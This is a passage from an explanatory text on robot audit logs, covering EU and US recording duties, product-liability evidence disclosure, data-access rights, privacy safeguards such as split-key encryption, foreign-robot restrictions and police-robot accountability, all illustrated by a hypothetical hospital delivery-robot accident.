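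For other robots, the main federal duties come from general laws on injuries and dangerous products. An employer must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours if a worker dies in a workplace accident, and within 24 hours if a worker is admitted to hospital or loses a limb or an eye. Employers with more than ten workers must also keep records of work injuries for five years, unless OSHA exempts their industry as low-hazard. A company that sells household robots must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Makers and hospitals must also report when a medical device, such as a surgical robot, may have killed or seriously injured someone.

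None of these rules requires a robot to carry a recorder. Suppose the delivery robot knocked over a nurse in an American hospital, and the nurse had to stay overnight for treatment. The hospital would have to report the injury to OSHA and keep its injury record for five years. That record would describe the injury and how it happened, but the OSHA rules wouldn't require the hospital to save the robot's camera images, rule version or motor commands. If the robot knocked over a visitor instead, the hospital wouldn't have to report it to OSHA, because the visitor isn't an employee.

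An American hospital that wants audit logs therefore has to ask for them when it buys the robot. It could use the EU's retention periods as a starting point, since a maker that also sells in Europe will have to build in some of the same recording functions.

### Who must record what, and for how long?

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must record or report | How long they must keep it, or how soon they must report it | Status in December 2026 |
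|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, section 1.1.9 | Makers of machinery | Evidence of interventions in software and changes to configuration | No period set | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, section 1.2.1 | Makers of machinery | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, section 1.2.1 | Makers of "self-evolving" machinery | Data on decisions by software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
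| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs of relevant events | At least six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; for AI in machinery, the Commission must write equivalent rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Logs under their control | At least six months | Same dates; not among the articles the Commission must carry over for machinery |
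| China's proposed recording standard | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | A project open for comment until 9 December |
| UN Regulation 157 | Makers of cars with automated lane-keeping | Listed events, with times and software versions | Until newer entries replace them | In force |
| California vehicle code | Makers of self-driving cars | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years after the collision | In force |
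| NHTSA's standing order | Companies with automated vehicles | Reports of certain crashes | Five days to report the most serious | Terms of the June 2025 version |
| OSHA rules | US employers, though those with ten or fewer workers and some low-hazard industries need only report the most serious cases | Work injuries, but not robot data | Injury records for five years; deaths reported within eight hours | In force |

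## Who may read the record, and who answers for what it shows?

Suppose that in March 2027 the delivery robot knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist. The hospital is in the EU and bought the robot new in January. The robot's storage holds the decision records and video, and the maker keeps a copy on a cloud company's server. The hospital has the rules, the maintenance records and its own security video. Its insurer has only hashes, which it can use to check whether a log is genuine but not to read it, and the visitor has no records.

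| Who wants the record | How they can get it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | A court order for disclosure, or a request for their own personal data | Needs a plausible claim for the first, and gets only data about themselves from the second |
| Hospital | The EU's Data Act, or its contract with the maker | Trade secrets |
| Insurer | Its policy with the hospital, or the visitor's claim if it has paid the visitor and taken the claim over | Has only the rights that the policy or the visitor's claim gives it |
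| Safety regulator | A reasoned request under the Machinery Regulation | The request must concern compliance |
| Investigator | Legal powers, if national law grants any | One hired by the hospital sees only what the hospital can supply |
| Nurse blamed for the accident | A request for their own personal data, or help from a union | The request doesn't cover the whole log |

### When a maker withholds the log

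The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It treats software as a product and covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030.

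A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The visitor normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is hard without the robot's data. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. A medical report and a witness might be enough. The maker must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate, which might mean the two minutes around the collision rather than a year of video.

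The court can protect trade secrets, for example by letting only lawyers and experts see them. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for companies defending against such claims, warn that makers may therefore have to compile and classify evidence as well as copy files. If a log entry contains only the code "0020", the maker might have to explain what it means.

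If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the robot was defective. The maker can try to rebut that presumption. The court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect, though this may be hard to apply when nobody knows what the defect was.

A court must also presume a defect in three other situations:

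- The robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The visitor faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, despite disclosure, and shows that a defect is likely.

The directive's introductory recitals give as an example of the first a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. A maker that leaves out a compulsory recorder could therefore find its case harder to defend.

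Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. The defendant in a product claim is usually the maker, and a hospital that only uses the robot isn't liable under the directive. If the only copy of the log were on the hospital's server, the maker could truthfully say it had nothing to disclose. The visitor would then have to rely on national rules for getting evidence from third parties, or sue the hospital for carelessness.

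A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order the users of high-risk AI systems, as well as their makers, to disclose evidence. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, date its formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament argued a year later over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and use AI, and doesn't give an injured visitor a right to compensation.

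A claim can also fail because too much time has passed. The visitor has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, up to a general limit of ten years after the robot went on sale. Some robots must record data about their safety decisions, but those data need to be kept for only one year. A maker that deleted them after a year could argue that they were no longer at its disposal, and courts have yet to decide whether the presumption would still apply.

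The visitor's rights will also depend on the country. Lanphear and colleagues reported in September 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and that five countries, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", which would make that presumption easier to obtain but may conflict with the directive.

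### What the hospital can demand

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, so the hospital has this right but the visitor doesn't. If the hospital can't read the data directly from the robot, the maker must supply the data it readily has, free and in the same quality as its own copy. The hospital can also have the data sent to an engineer of its choice.

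The right may not cover the most useful parts of a decision record. The Data Act's recitals exclude information that a company's proprietary software infers from raw data. The hospital could demand the scanner's distance readings, but the maker could argue that "person, 94% confidence" and the planner's reasons are inferences.

Trade secrets are another limit. The maker can insist on confidentiality measures before it shares them. In exceptional circumstances, it can refuse to share them if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. A maker that refuses must give its reasons in writing and notify the authorities, according to the text of the law on the site of the data protection firm DATUREX. The hospital can complain to the same authorities.

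The European Commission has proposed making it easier for makers to refuse. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that the draft would drop the requirement for exceptional circumstances and change "highly likely" to "likely". A maker could also refuse if its secrets were at high risk of reaching companies from countries with weaker protection. A draft opinion from a European Parliament committee (2026) would keep refusal as a last resort. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) cites industry groups that don't expect Parliament to settle its position before early 2027.

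A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty if its purchase contract entitles it to complete decision records, including the planner's output and the guard's verdicts. Under the Data Act, the maker can use non-personal data from the robot only if its contract with the hospital allows it, so the hospital should also check whether it has agreed to let the maker train new models on data from its corridors.

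### How American litigants obtain a log

American courts generally give litigants wider access, but usually only after someone has sued. In federal court, each side can demand any relevant material that isn't legally privileged, if the request is proportionate to the case. The other side normally has 30 days to respond. A litigant can also subpoena records from organisations outside the lawsuit, and state courts have similar rules. For example, a nurse injured by a hospital's robot usually can't sue the hospital, because workers' compensation replaces that claim, but can sue the robot's maker and subpoena the hospital's logs.

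A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A lawyer's letter in the first few days could therefore matter more than the lawsuit, since a robot may soon overwrite its video. If a company carelessly loses electronic data that nobody can replace, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU's presumption does not require intent, which makes it a stronger incentive to produce the log.

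### Privacy and the useful log

Video that shows how the robot hit the visitor may also show patients in hospital gowns and a nurse crying in a side room. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot's mobility and many sensors let it collect far more than a fixed camera can, and that people have extracted proprietary information from commercial robots with simple prompts. EU data protection law requires the hospital to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it, but an investigator would prefer that the hospital keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter.

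| Protection | How it helps | What it can cost an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Old video no longer exists to leak or misuse | The video is gone if the visitor complains late and the robot didn't detect the contact |
| Redaction on the robot | Faces and bodies are blurred before anyone sees them | Blurring may hide where the visitor was looking, and engineers can't rerun the controller on the exact image it used |
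| Encryption with split keys | No single organisation can watch the video | Keyholders may be slow, disagree or lose their keys |
| Sealed storage | Staff can't browse the video, which stays closed unless there is an incident | Whoever defines "incident" can keep it closed, and nobody learns from near misses |

Redaction is also unreliable if the robot uses the same software to find people for blurring and for braking, because the robot will not blur anyone it failed to notice. The collision video would then show the visitor clearly, which helps the investigator, but every other video of a person the robot missed would also leave that person unblurred.

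Split keys work by a method called secret sharing. Suppose the key to the video is the number 7. Software picks a random slope, say 3, to make the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the hospital the point (1, 10), the insurer (2, 13) and a patients' representative (3, 16), then deletes the key. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where x is zero. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could have any value at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that stops a single point from revealing anything about the key.

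With this arrangement, the hospital can't open the video alone or stop the other two keyholders from opening it. The patients' representative also has a say in whether an incident is serious enough to justify opening it. But two keyholders could still agree to look without good reason, so the system should log every opening.

The hospital could combine these methods according to how sensitive each type of data is. Speeds, distances, rule versions and guard verdicts reveal fairly little about patients and take up little space, so the hospital could keep them for as long as someone might sue. It could encrypt the video with split keys and delete it after 30 days, unless a collision, a hard stop or a complaint triggers a hold. Deleting video won't break the log's hash chain if the chain contains only a hash of each image.

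### Remote access and foreign-made robots

A connection that uploads logs to the maker may also let someone send commands to the robot. The US government cited the risks of spying and remote control when it restricted foreign-made robots in July 2026. The telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), published a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use data from such robots "to surveil Americans" or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

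New models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" can no longer get the FCC authorisation they need for sale in the United States, unless the Department of War approves them. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* says the definition includes autonomous mobile robots, humanoids and four-legged robots, so it could well cover a foreign-made hospital delivery robot. The rule applies whatever the maker's nationality, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to target China.

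Robots that already had authorisation can stay on sale and in use, and the FCC will allow security updates for them until 2029, as Paganini (2026) explains in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. An American hospital that buys one should ask how it will get updates after that.

Where a robot was made is only a rough guide to who can read its records. An American-made robot could send its video to a poorly secured server, while a foreign one could store everything inside the hospital. In either case, the hospital can block connections it hasn't approved, hold the encryption keys itself and make remote commands pass through the guard and the recorder.

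### Recording who sent a police robot

Police robots raise more serious surveillance concerns because their operators may want to watch people. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, proposes that human operators decide where a police robot goes and how it interacts with people, and that audit logs automatically record their commands. The robot could still steer around obstacles by itself. If an algorithm suggests a patrol area, a person would have to be involved in the decision.

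These logs would mainly record people's choices, whereas most of the records described so far concern the machine's. If a robot turned up outside a place of worship, an auditor could find out who sent it. The log couldn't show whether that person had thought about the decision or merely clicked "accept" on the algorithm's suggestion, so also recording the suggestion and the operator's reason would help.

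Under the proposals, police would normally have to announce where patrol robots will operate and why, which would let residents check whether some neighbourhoods get robots and others get human officers. After each deployment, police would disclose its purpose, the types of data collected and the outcome. Outside officials, such as state attorneys general, would carry out routine audits, and people harmed by violations might be able to sue.

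Another proposal would require vendors to be able to disable robots that police misuse. That is a useful check on the police, but it is also the kind of remote control that the US security agencies fear. A vendor could reduce the danger by limiting the remote command to a safe stop and requiring a second organisation to approve it.

### How responsibility divides

Suppose the hospital wrote the delivery robot's rules, an AI company supplied the planner to the robot's maker, and a catering contractor runs the robots each day. The record might point to any of them:

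| What the record shows | Who may have to compensate the visitor |
|---|---|
| A planner update made the robot cut corners | The maker and the AI company |
| The hospital's rules said 10 centimetres instead of 100 | The hospital, if it was careless, and the maker, if the robot should have rejected the setting |
| The contractor had switched off the guard to deliver lunches faster | The contractor, if it was careless, and the maker, if the guard was unreasonably easy to switch off |
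| The robot was stationary and the visitor walked into it | Perhaps nobody |

Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker and the AI company are both liable for a defective planner that the maker built into the robot. The maker is still liable if an update under its control introduced the defect after the sale. Claims against the hospital and the contractor would usually depend on national negligence law.

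The rules themselves are harder to classify. Under the directive's recitals, information isn't a product, so a company that sold the hospital a rulebook in plain English might not be liable as a manufacturer. If it sold the same rules as code that runs in the guard, it probably would be.

The visitor doesn't have to work out each company's share. Suppose a court sets the compensation at €60,000 and finds both the maker and the AI company liable. The visitor can collect the whole sum from the maker, which can then pursue the AI company under national law. If the AI company's share were 30 per cent, the maker would recover €18,000. It would recover nothing if the AI company was a small business when it released the planner and the maker had agreed in their contract not to seek repayment. Any fault on the hospital's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the visitor, although the visitor's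 own carelessness can.

The details of the log therefore matter most in the dispute between the companies. The AI company can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the robot's design or its maker's instructions. If the record shows that the planner chose "wait" and the maker's software lost the message, the AI company has a good defence. But if the maker holds the only copy, the AI company has to trust its opponent's evidence.

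### The nearest worker

A detailed log can make blame fall on whoever touched the robot last. It may name the nurse who pressed "resume" four seconds before a collision, but not the manager who cut the number of staff watching the robots or the engineer who made the warning light too small. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although the NTSB had also criticised the company's supervision.

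But without a log, the nurse may be unable to rebut a manager who says the robot was working properly. In the staged exoskeleton accident, the recorder's data supported Paul's denial that he had used the machine to push his co-worker. The hospital robot's log could similarly show that the nurse pressed the stop button in time and the robot kept moving, or that the screen had shown the path as clear.

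A log's fairness to workers depends partly on what it records besides their actions. The hospital can record who approved each rule, who reduced the staffing and who dismissed earlier warnings, with the same care as it records button presses. If only managers can read the log, they can cite a nurse's button press and omit that the robot's screen was faulty. The hospital can instead show the nurse what the robot displayed at the time, and give the nurse and their union the relevant records before any disciplinary interview.
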